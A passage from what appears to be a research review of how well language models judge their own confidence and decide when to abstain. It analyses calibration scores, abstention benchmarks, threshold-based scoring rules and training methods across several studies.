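| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. The developers don't publish the sizes, so "larger" here means the more expensive product, such as Opus rather than Sonnet. One exception was GPT-5 with low reasoning, which did slightly worse than the smaller Mini and Nano.

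In every pair the larger model also got more answers right, so the comparison isn't matched for accuracy. Subtracting the constant forecast is only a rough correction, but it changes the result for some families. The larger Claude models keep their lead. GPT-5 with standard reasoning loses its lead over Mini and Nano, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls slightly behind Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, but Gemini's depends more on its accuracy, and its improvement over the constant forecast is half as large.

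Nano's result may overstate how well it tracks its own knowledge, because it failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, more than any other model. Across the models, most of these failures came on the word-recall questions, often because the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers replaced each missing answer with a random one at 25% confidence. Most of those random answers are wrong, so a model that refuses over copyright is scored as if it had doubted a wrong answer.

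The improvement can also come from knowing which kinds of question are hard. A volunteer who answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each, got 88% of the mathematics, 92% of the spatial puzzles, 56% of the word recall and 28% of the unknowable questions right. If she had stated her accuracy on each kind as her confidence for every question of that kind, her Brier score would have been 0.157, compared with 0.224 if she had always stated her overall average. The difference of 0.068 is about as large as the improvement for the best models in the table.

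On the unknowable questions, models tended to state a confidence of 25%, although they were right far more often than that. The prompt defined 25 as "guessing randomly among the 4 options", which partly explains the number. These models had recognised a kind of question they couldn't answer from knowledge.

### Confidence relative to ability

For tasks with two options, a measure from psychology, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, controls for ability more directly. Its ideal value is 1. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the other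 two used 10,000 each.

Each cell gives d′ on the task itself, then AUROC for confidence, then the ratio.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24, 0.87, 0.86 | 3.24, 0.80, 0.69 | 3.27, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 0.73, 0.87 | 2.52, 0.63, 0.65 | 2.30, 0.67, 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 0.77, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.57, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.55, 0.69 |

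DeepSeek's confidence, as measured by AUROC, is informative about sentiment but nearly useless for missing words. Its ratio, however, is about 0.7 on both tasks. DeepSeek is much worse at spotting a missing word, so it has less information to base its confidence on. Across the nine combinations, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. A frontier model's low AUROC on a hard test may therefore mean only that the test is hard for it.

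The ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 show that these models' confidence reflects much of the available information, but that information may not be about the models themselves. An enthusiastic sentence is easy for any reader to classify, so a model could be highly confident about it without monitoring its own performance. Servajean and Servajean don't claim that the models do this monitoring.

The researchers also varied the instructions, warning the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion, which reflects which answer it favours, moved away from the risky answer on all three tasks. On sentiment, it went from −0.63 with one warning to 0.93 with the opposite one. The other two models mostly shifted the same way, but less. The warnings had less effect on d′, which measures how well the models told the sentences apart. The researchers found no clear change in it in 23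 of 27 comparisons between instructions. Three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5, whose d′ on the missing-word task changed by about 40%.

### Do frontier models decline the right questions?

Abstention can also reveal whether a model recognises its likely errors, but the number of questions it declines depends on its confidence threshold for answering. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), developers have encouraged low thresholds by ranking models on accuracy alone. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher.

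OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer model made about a third as many errors and gave almost as many right answers.

To see whether more caution alone could explain this, suppose o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it also declined 52%. Out of 100 questions, it would have kept 48 of its 99 answers:

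| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| o4-mini, withholding answers at random | 11.6 | 36.4 | 52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

Declining at random would have cost o4-mini about 12 of its 24 right answers. The newer model has only two fewer.

This suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini declines selectively, but the comparison is between two different models, and the newer one may know more facts or different ones. If it could answer 46 of the 100 questions correctly when made to answer them all, it could decline 52 at random and still get about 22 right and 26 wrong. If it could answer only 24 correctly, then it would have got just two of the 52 declined questions right. OpenAI doesn't report the model's accuracy when it must answer every question. An accuracy of 46% seems unlikely, since o4-mini managed 24% while answering nearly every question,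 but only testing gpt-5-thinking-mini without letting it decline could rule it out.

The same reasoning applies to newer models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

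Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, publishes accuracy and net scores for its leading models, and subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The table includes results from two versions of the test. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the shares come from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. "Declined" includes partial answers.

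| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are successive versions from one developer, which makes them a somewhat better pair to compare than OpenAI's. In figures from Artificial Analysis, 3.1 Pro answered 19 fewer questions per 100 than 3 Pro. If 3 Pro had withheld that many answers at random, it would have given 11 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones. Instead, 3.1 Pro gave 1 fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. As with the OpenAI pair, though to a lesser degree, this comparison is weakened because training may have changed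 what the model knows as well as when it declines to answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon provides stronger evidence because its result is hard to explain unless it selects which questions to decline. It declined 37 of every 100 questions and got 93% of the rest right. Random declining would mean it could also answer about 93% of the declined questions correctly. But the highest accuracy of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 68%. If Carbon would also score no higher than 68% when made to answer every question, it would get at most about nine of the 37 declined questions right, or a quarter.

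This argument doesn't work for a model that rarely declines. Claude Fable 5.1's results would fit declining at random if it knew the answers to 76% of the questions, which isn't far above its measured accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 60.1% of the hard factual questions in a set Anthropic uses internally and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Its results would also fit declining at random if it knew 69% of the answers, which is possible given these figures.

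Net scores have risen a great deal since the test launched in November 2025. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first with a net score of only 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version of the test. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the third of which got 65% right, so it got at most about 21% wrong. Models have become both more accurate and less likely to give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one.

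A low hallucination rate is, on its own, weak evidence that a model can tell which questions it can answer, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, has the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI gives one reason a small model might do well on this measure. If it knows no Māori, it can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out which ones it can answer. Declining them all is sensible for the small model, but it involves recognising the language rather than judging individual answers.

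### Signs of difficulty that any reader could see

A large model could do something similar with subtler signs. Questions about an obscure village official are harder than questions about a famous president, and an exact date is harder to give than a century. A model that lowers its confidence when it sees a rare name or a technical term will often be right to do so. Its confidence will vary from question to question and have a good AUROC, and it will decline questions it would mostly have got wrong. But anyone who can recognise a rare name could make the same predictions without knowing which answers the model has learned.

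A model's confidence may also reflect how hard a question looks, rather than uniform caution or knowledge of its own errors. To see how well such a signal can do, suppose models X and Y each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 25. X alone is right on 15, and Y alone is right on the other 15.

Suppose also that an observer who knows nothing about either model rates the questions by general difficulty. He rates the 45 that both models get right as easy, the 25 that both get wrong as hard, and the remaining 30 as medium. His ratings predict X's results with an AUROC of 0.95, and Y's equally well. But he gives the same rating to all 30 questions on which the models' results differ, so he can't tell which model will be right.

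An AUROC of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence tracks its own knowledge. The 30 questions that only one of the models gets right are more informative. If X tends to be more confident on the 15 that only it gets right than on the 15 that only Y gets right, general difficulty can't fully explain its confidence.

### Testing a model against another model's confidence

A researcher can test whether two models, X and Y, have information about themselves without defining difficulty. She asks each model how likely it is to answer each question correctly, then grades its answers. She uses each model's confidence to predict both its own results and the other's, which gives four AUROCs. If each model's confidence predicts its own results better than the other's confidence does, both have some information about themselves.

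Each model's confidence has to be tested against both models' results, because one model may simply be a better judge of difficulty. Suppose X's confidence predicts X's own results with an AUROC of 0.80, and Y's confidence predicts X's results with an AUROC of 0.72. X could have self-knowledge, or it could be better at judging difficulty in general. If X's confidence also predicts Y's results with an AUROC of 0.80, while Y's own confidence has an AUROC of only 0.72, then X is the better judge of both models and neither has a special advantage in predicting itself. Adding the two AUROCs for models predicting their own results and subtracting the two for models predicting each other's gives zero. If X's confidence had scored only 0.72 for Y's results and Y's own had scored 0.80, the total would have been 0.16.

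The models should also be about equally accurate. If Y knows far more than X, Y will be confident on many questions that X can't answer, and even a rough sense of being a weaker model would help X predict its own results better than Y can. Y should also judge the question without seeing X's answer, because checking that answer against its own knowledge is a different skill.

Even a positive result needs a further comparison within each subject area, because model X may have been trained on more medical text than model Y and therefore state higher confidence on every medical question.

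Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, comparing two models trained on different text. They found a modest advantage, but they had first trained the models to predict their own success, so the result can't show what a chat model's ordinary stated confidence reflects.

### One scale of difficulty in nineteen models

The case for shared cues in frontier models comes mainly from *LLM Metacognition*, a post by the company Pareto about a study of 19 models by Moran and colleagues. They used SQuAD, a test in which a model normally reads a Wikipedia passage and finds the answer in it, but they removed the passages so the models had to rely on memory. Before answering, each model had to say whether it thought it could answer correctly, giving its reasoning first and then a yes or no.

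The models' predictions had F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.8. F1 combines the share of yes predictions that were correct with the share of correctly answered questions for which the model predicted yes. It is a weak test of discrimination, because a model that predicts yes for every question and answers half of them correctly would score 0.67.

Across the 19 models, the average share of yes predictions had no clear relation to average accuracy. The fitted slope was 0.097, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence rose one for one with accuracy. With only 19 models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relation. Claude models were cautious and GPT models were eager, which suggests that each developer's training largely sets the threshold for predicting yes.

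Moran and colleagues then compared the models' predictions question by question. They assumed that each model gives every question a hidden score and answers yes when the score is above its own cutoff. This let them estimate the correlation between two models' hidden scores from their yes and no replies, even if one model answered yes much more often. They did this for every pair of models and looked for factors that would explain the correlations. One factor, which they interpret as difficulty, explained 55% of the variance. They conclude that the models all estimate difficulty from the question in the same way and differ mainly in how cautious they are.

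A second factor explained another 30%. The post attributes it to a statistical artefact from models that say yes, or no, to almost everything. A check scrambled the questions but kept each model's share of yes replies. According to the post's text, a factor explaining roughly 25% still appeared, but a figure caption puts the largest factor in the scrambled data at about 2%. If the caption is right, chance doesn't explain the second factor, and the claim that the models share a single scale is much weaker.

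The researchers also tried to reproduce the pattern in another model, Mistral-7B. They steered it by adding, at various strengths, the average difference between its activations when it said yes and when it said no. For each of the 19 models, they chose the strength that made Mistral's replies most similar to that model's. The replies matched on roughly 80% of the questions, and the chosen strength correlated closely with each model's cutoff (R² = 0.78).

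Two models that each say yes to 90% of the questions will agree on 82% of them even if their replies are unrelated, so a high match can come from copying how often a model says yes. The link between strength and cutoff has the same problem, since the researchers calculate the cutoff from the share of yes replies, which the added activations change. The experiment shows that one adjustment can make a small model more or less likely to say yes. The match would have to exceed what the yes rates alone produce to show that Mistral shares the other models' ranking of questions.

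A more basic problem is that models with self-knowledge could also make similar predictions. Models trained on much the same text tend to know the same facts, so accurate predictions about their own results would be similar too. In the earlier example, if X and Y predicted their own results perfectly, their predictions would still agree on 70 of the 100 questions, because both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 25. If the 19 models' predictions were more alike than their actual results, that would be evidence against self-knowledge, but Moran and colleagues don't report that comparison.

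They ask whether anything useful remains in the predictions once the shared factor is removed, but they don't answer the question. Any knowledge a model has specifically about itself would be in that remainder. A researcher could look for it by checking whether each model's remainder predicts that model's errors better than the errors of the other 18.

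## Does telling a model to be careful make it selective?

How readily a model answers seems to depend largely on its training, but users can try to change this with an instruction. Telling a model to be careful may make it decline more questions, which helps only if it would have got those questions wrong. Researchers can test this by putting a scoring rule in the prompt, because the rule determines when the model should decline.

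### A rule for when to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns t, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns this much on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining always scores t, so answering has a higher expected score only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a model should answer a question it has an 80% chance of getting right and decline one where its chance is 60%.

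A model that declines questions at random can score lower than one that declines them all. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, consider a model that has a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions and a 40% chance on another 60. It earns 60 points on average if it answers all 100, and 75 if it declines them all. If it answers only the 40 it is more likely to get right, it averages 81 points, 36 from those answers and 45 from declining the rest. If it declines 60 at random instead, it averages only 69.

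A model that follows the rule declines more questions as t rises. If it declines a question at one t, it also declines it at every higher t, as long as the stated threshold doesn't change its estimate of p. Passing both checks doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, since a model that declines everything also passes.

### Offering a way to decline

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether open models follow this rule, which Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. The main test used 12 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon also ran exploratory tests on eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

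The models answered short factual questions under the rule at several values of t. In some runs, Moon added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models declined to answer in a subset of 500 questions.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and line, t = 0.5 | Rule and line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
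| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

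Even without a scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. It both offers a way to decline and limits the reply to a few words, but the offer seems to matter more. Abstention was 9% when Moon stated the rule at t = 0.75 and asked only for a short reply, compared with 55% when Moon dropped the rule and allowed "I don't know".

The models already declined so many questions at t = 0.5 that abstention had little room to rise. But with the line, four of the exploratory models declined only 38% to 66% of the questions, and raising t to 0.9 added at most 3.4 percentage points.

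The models also failed the check on individual questions. With the rule alone, the checkpoints declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions. With the line, this happened on at most 7.6% of questions, because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. Declining that often would fit the rule if a model put its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question. But the released OLMo 3 declined at least 97% of the questions, and when asked for its confidence, it stated 90% or more for 93% of its answers.

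### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of p. Moon tested this by showing the model its own answer, telling it the chance that the answer was correct (for example, 80%), and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9.

Moon scored the response so that a model that follows the rule exactly gets 1 and a model that ignores t gets 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The score is strict, since a model with the right thresholds but a gradual response could get 0.22 or less. But the thresholds were wrong too. The released OLMo 3 became more likely than not to give its answer at a stated chance of 55% when t was 0.5 and 68% when t was 0.9, so its threshold moved by 13 points instead of 40.

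The models did somewhat better when the prompt left out the actual question and answer, with an average score of 0.182. Some seemed to weigh the stated chance against their own judgement of the answer, so the test doesn't show that they can't compare two numbers.

Two larger models did better on the test with real answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although Moon used only 20 questions for them. Yet raising t barely changed how often they declined ordinary questions, as the table above shows. They could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt without applying it to their own chance of being right.

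### Which questions did the models keep?

A model that declines 91% of questions regardless of t isn't following the rule, but it may still answer the questions it is more likely to get right. To test this, Moon used the answers each model gave when told never to abstain. Those answers were right 47% of the time overall, but about 85% of the time on the 7% to 9% of questions that the models still answered with the extra line, so the models weren't declining at random.

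Moon then picked the same number of questions with the highest P(True). Accuracy on these was 87% to 89%, 2 to 4 points higher than on the questions the models chose themselves. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The line therefore had an effect close to a uniform shift, since the models seem to have applied a stricter cutoff to a ranking they already had. Selecting questions by P(True), measured without the line, gave about the same accuracy. So the matched comparison rules out indiscriminate refusal, but it provides no evidence that the line helped the models recognise more of their errors.

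This does not prove that the ranking stayed the same. Two sets of questions can have equal accuracy without containing the same questions, and at t = 0.75 the results are consistent with P(True) being up to 9 points better or up to 6 points worse. Two Tulu 3 checkpoints selected questions better than P(True) did. The questions the models kept may also have been easy for any model.

A model with the average results at the stricter cutoff, t = 0.75, would get 235 of the 500 questions right if it answered them all. With the line, it would answer only 45, getting about 38 right and 7 wrong. It would avoid 258 errors but withhold 197 right answers.

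With the rule alone, the comparison is less clear. For every 100 questions the models declined, they withheld about 7 more right answers than P(True) would have, but the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the checkpoints. It also depended on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts, and on the grader, because many replies neither gave an answer nor explicitly abstained.

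### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software can apply the threshold instead. In an analysis added after the main results, Moon took the answer each model gave when told never to abstain, corrected its P(True) using graded answers, and kept the answer only if the corrected value was above t. The table compares this method with the extra line. The last two columns show the average score per question minus the average score for declining every question.

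| t | Answered, line | Answered, external | Right, line | Right, external | Gain, line | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The external threshold responds to t by design. It clearly did better at t = 0.5, where it helped all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it allowed many more answers. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. Both methods fell far short of perfect selection, which would have gained 0.237 at t = 0.5 and 0.119 at 0.75.

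These figures also depend on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, it accepted 29% of the answers at t = 0.75. It scored worse than declining every question, and 0.071 below the extra line. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious but still beat the extra line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. The correction never reverses the order of two answers, so the problem was where it placed the cutoff.

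### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to follow the rule. The training used 2,276 trivia questions with t at 0.5 and 0.9, and taught the model to answer only when its corrected P(True) was above t. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. But at 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers.

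Training with four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of the questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never answered a question it had declined at a lower threshold. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough. The result also comes from a single training run, which used more examples than before.

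Asking for short replies disrupted both versions. At t = 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to about 93%. The model trained on four thresholds also answered 93% with the same request.

To check whether the training had taught self-knowledge, Moon trained another copy to decline questions a different model was likely to get wrong. That copy selected questions just as well, so Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally difficult. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when trained on its own results than on another model's, but Moon trained it only once and tested it on 500 questions.

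Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state its corrected P(True) as its confidence. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Across the three, the Brier score still improved by 0.296 because the original model had been so overconfident, but AUROC was 0.29 below that of the corrected P(True).

The released checkpoints shifted in the other direction, with average confidence on multiple-choice questions rising by 0.088 between two stages of their developers' training while accuracy hardly changed. AUROC changed by no more than 0.016 in any of the four models, so the increase in confidence was close to uniform.

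### Penalties in larger models

Larger models may respond to the threshold t more than small ones do. Kalai and colleagues found, according to Moon, that four frontier models abstained more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no response when they varied the penalty for errors. They tested models that included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions ranging from school mathematics to expert-level science. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. Answering pays when:

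p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 3 therefore gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 100 gives one of 0.99. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Their mistake was to keep answering almost everything, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

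The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, scores adjusted for penalty size rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5-nano.

Such gains could come from declining more often, even if the confidence scores didn't identify the right questions to decline. Declining every question would have scored 0, and all ten models in this comparison scored below 0 even with the external threshold. Wang and colleagues instead take such gains as evidence that the models have useful information about their errors and fail to act on it.

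### Rewards for abstaining

In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), rewarding abstention had more effect than raising the penalty for wrong answers. The researchers ask the model for a confidence score, tell it the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and give it principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, it must then give its best guess, which shows whether it would have been right. OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini lacks this information.

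The table shows the results of changing one payoff at a time for the model labeled GPT-5 mini in the paper, although the appendix gives the identifier of GPT-5.5. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld | d′ | c |
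|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.70 | 90.0% | 48.1% | 1.23 | −0.66 |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 0.01 | 94.2% | 40.0% | 1.32 | −0.91 |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.99 | 90.6% | 47.4% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| 1, −1, 40 | never | 67.7% | 77.6% | 1.22 | 0.15 |

Making the penalty 100 times larger had almost no effect, even though the model should then have answered only when nearly certain. Making the reward for abstaining 100 times larger led the model to withhold many more wrong answers, but also many more right ones. Its sensitivity stayed at about 1.2 while its criterion rose, as expected from a general increase in caution.

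These results may be consistent with Moon's, even though t is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. A reward of 40 points, when a right answer earns 1, is also far outside the range Moon tested.

Zong and colleagues conclude that their full method makes abstention better targeted, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. For GPT-5 mini, adding the principles raised this measure from 0.38 to 0.44, but d′ stayed at about 1.2. The measure can rise just because a model that answered too readily becomes more cautious. The reward of 40 points gave 0.45 without any principles.

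A simple cutoff on stated confidence did slightly better than the full method for this model. When the model answered 56% of the questions under each method, 32% of its answers were wrong with the cutoff and 36% with the full method.

The results were more favourable for a small model, Llama-3-8B. Allowing it to say "I don't know" was enough alone to cut the share of questions it answered from 96% to 0.2%. With the full method, it answered 45% and scored 0.49 on the measure of targeting, compared with 0.28 for a cutoff on stated confidence at the same coverage. This gap is partly due to the model's forced guesses being worse under the full method, which made its abstentions look better targeted. The full method still selected better when only the answers given are counted, but by much less. It produced about 22 right and 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 19 right and 26 wrong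 for the cutoff.

### Asking for both caution and confidence

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, used instructions to change the model's stated confidence instead of its decision to answer. They asked each question five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. In the wording reproduced in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the cautious instruction tells the model to avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence, which requires it to be selective. The very cautious instruction adds that the model should give low confidence "on almost all of the answers", which calls for a nearly uniform reduction.

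In one example, the very cautious instruction lowered GPT-3.5's confidence and also made its scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had originally stated 100% confidence in its answers to counting questions, although only half were right. With the instruction, about 90% of the answers given at 100% confidence were right, and about 10% of those given at 10% confidence were. The researchers report that AUROC rose by 29% and ECE fell by 16%. Because nearly all the original scores were tied, the instruction may have led the model to express differences in certainty that it could already detect. The model also wrote new answers, so the two sets of scores don't refer to the same answers.

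The full method combines the five replies by multiplying three numbers:

confidence = average confidence × answer agreement × confidence consistency

Answer agreement is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Confidence consistency is 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average of the five confidence scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree, the result is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.54.

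Both ECE and AUROC improved on average. The table compares the method with a single ordinary prompt and with five repetitions of that prompt. The results are averaged over five sets of questions, and the models reasoned step by step in every case.

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one prompt | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5, five repetitions | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| GPT-3.5, five instructions | 0.117 | 0.754 |
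| Llama 3 70B, one prompt | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 70B, five repetitions | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3 70B, five instructions | 0.075 | 0.745 |

ECE could have fallen without any improvement in discrimination. Two of the three numbers in the formula can't exceed 1, so multiplying by them can only lower the average confidence, which can reduce ECE because these models were overconfident. The ECE figures for Llama 3 are also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.033 for the method on legal questions in one table and 0.209 in another.

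The rise in AUROC shows better separation of right and wrong answers, but much of it comes from asking several times. Repeating the ordinary prompt accounted for 0.166 of the 0.190 gain for GPT-3.5 and about half of the gain for Llama 3. The rest may come from varying the instructions or from the different formula for combining the replies. With this method, GPT-4's AUROC actually fell from 0.841 to 0.776 on business ethics questions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

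## When training lowers a model's confidence, what has the model learned?

Prompts mostly change how readily a model answers, and there is little evidence that they help it recognise more of its errors. Training could do more, because it changes the parameters and can use thousands of the model's right and wrong answers. But a model that becomes less confident during training may have learned only how often it is wrong overall.

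Some researchers train a model to state a probability. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that further training can teach a model to express useful probability estimates in words, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers train a model to refuse. In R-Tuning, a 2024 method described in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers ask the model a set of training questions, label the ones beyond its knowledge "I don't know", and train it on those labels. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

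### Why the average comes first

Many of these methods use the Brier score as a penalty. The penalty falls when a model's average confidence moves closer to its accuracy, and when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model has only a weak signal about its errors, almost all of the improvement comes from adjusting its average confidence.

The earlier model, which states 90% for every answer and gets 60% right, can lower its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24 by stating 60% every time. Suppose it also has a weak signal that could sort 200 answers into two groups of 100, with 65 right in one and 55 in the other. Stating 65% for the first group and 55% for the second lowers the score only slightly more, to 0.2375. The uniform drop to 60% provides 97% of the total improvement but leaves AUROC at 0.50, while using the signal raises AUROC to 0.55.

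Training also pushes much harder towards the first step. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected penalty changes with p at this rate:

2(p − q)

At a confidence of 0.90, the rate is 0.50 for the stronger group and 0.70 for the weaker one, so both push confidence down. At 0.60, the rates are −0.10 and +0.10, so the remaining push is weak and goes in opposite directions for the two groups. Chance differences between training examples can easily hide it. Separating the groups matters more when the signal is stronger. If the groups were 80% and 30% right, as in the earlier example, separation would provide two-fifths of the total improvement.

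Terven and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-14B's confidence scores improved from rescaling alone and how much from learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. They kept the model's answers to trivia questions fixed. With P(True) as the confidence score, the Brier score was 0.314. Platt scaling, which can't change the ranking here, lowered it to 0.189. They then trained a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether each answer was right. After the same kind of scaling, the copy's Brier score was 0.154, and AUROC had risen from 0.779 to 0.852. The copy had therefore learned to separate the answers better, but Platt scaling alone accounted for 0.125 of the 0.160 improvement in Brier score, without the model learning anything new about the answers.

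In a control, the researchers used the same 8,000 graded answers only to fit another correction to the original P(True). AUROC stayed at 0.779, so the extra graded answers were not the explanation.

The better ranking also carried over to NQ-Open, questions the copy hadn't trained on, where AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.787. But the system still scored slightly lower than it would have by declining every question, because the automatic grader marked 43% of its answers wrong. Correcting some of the grader's mistakes brought the score closer to zero but didn't establish a gain. The copy had learned a ranking that transferred, but the correction that turned it into probabilities still reflected the trivia questions.

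### A small model trained on its own results

A model can also learn to state a confidence based on how often it answers a question correctly over repeated attempts. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

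The paper calls this signal self-consistency, but computing it requires the correct answers, which a user may not have. The same count had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, but this isn't a realistic limit on what agreement among repeated answers could achieve.

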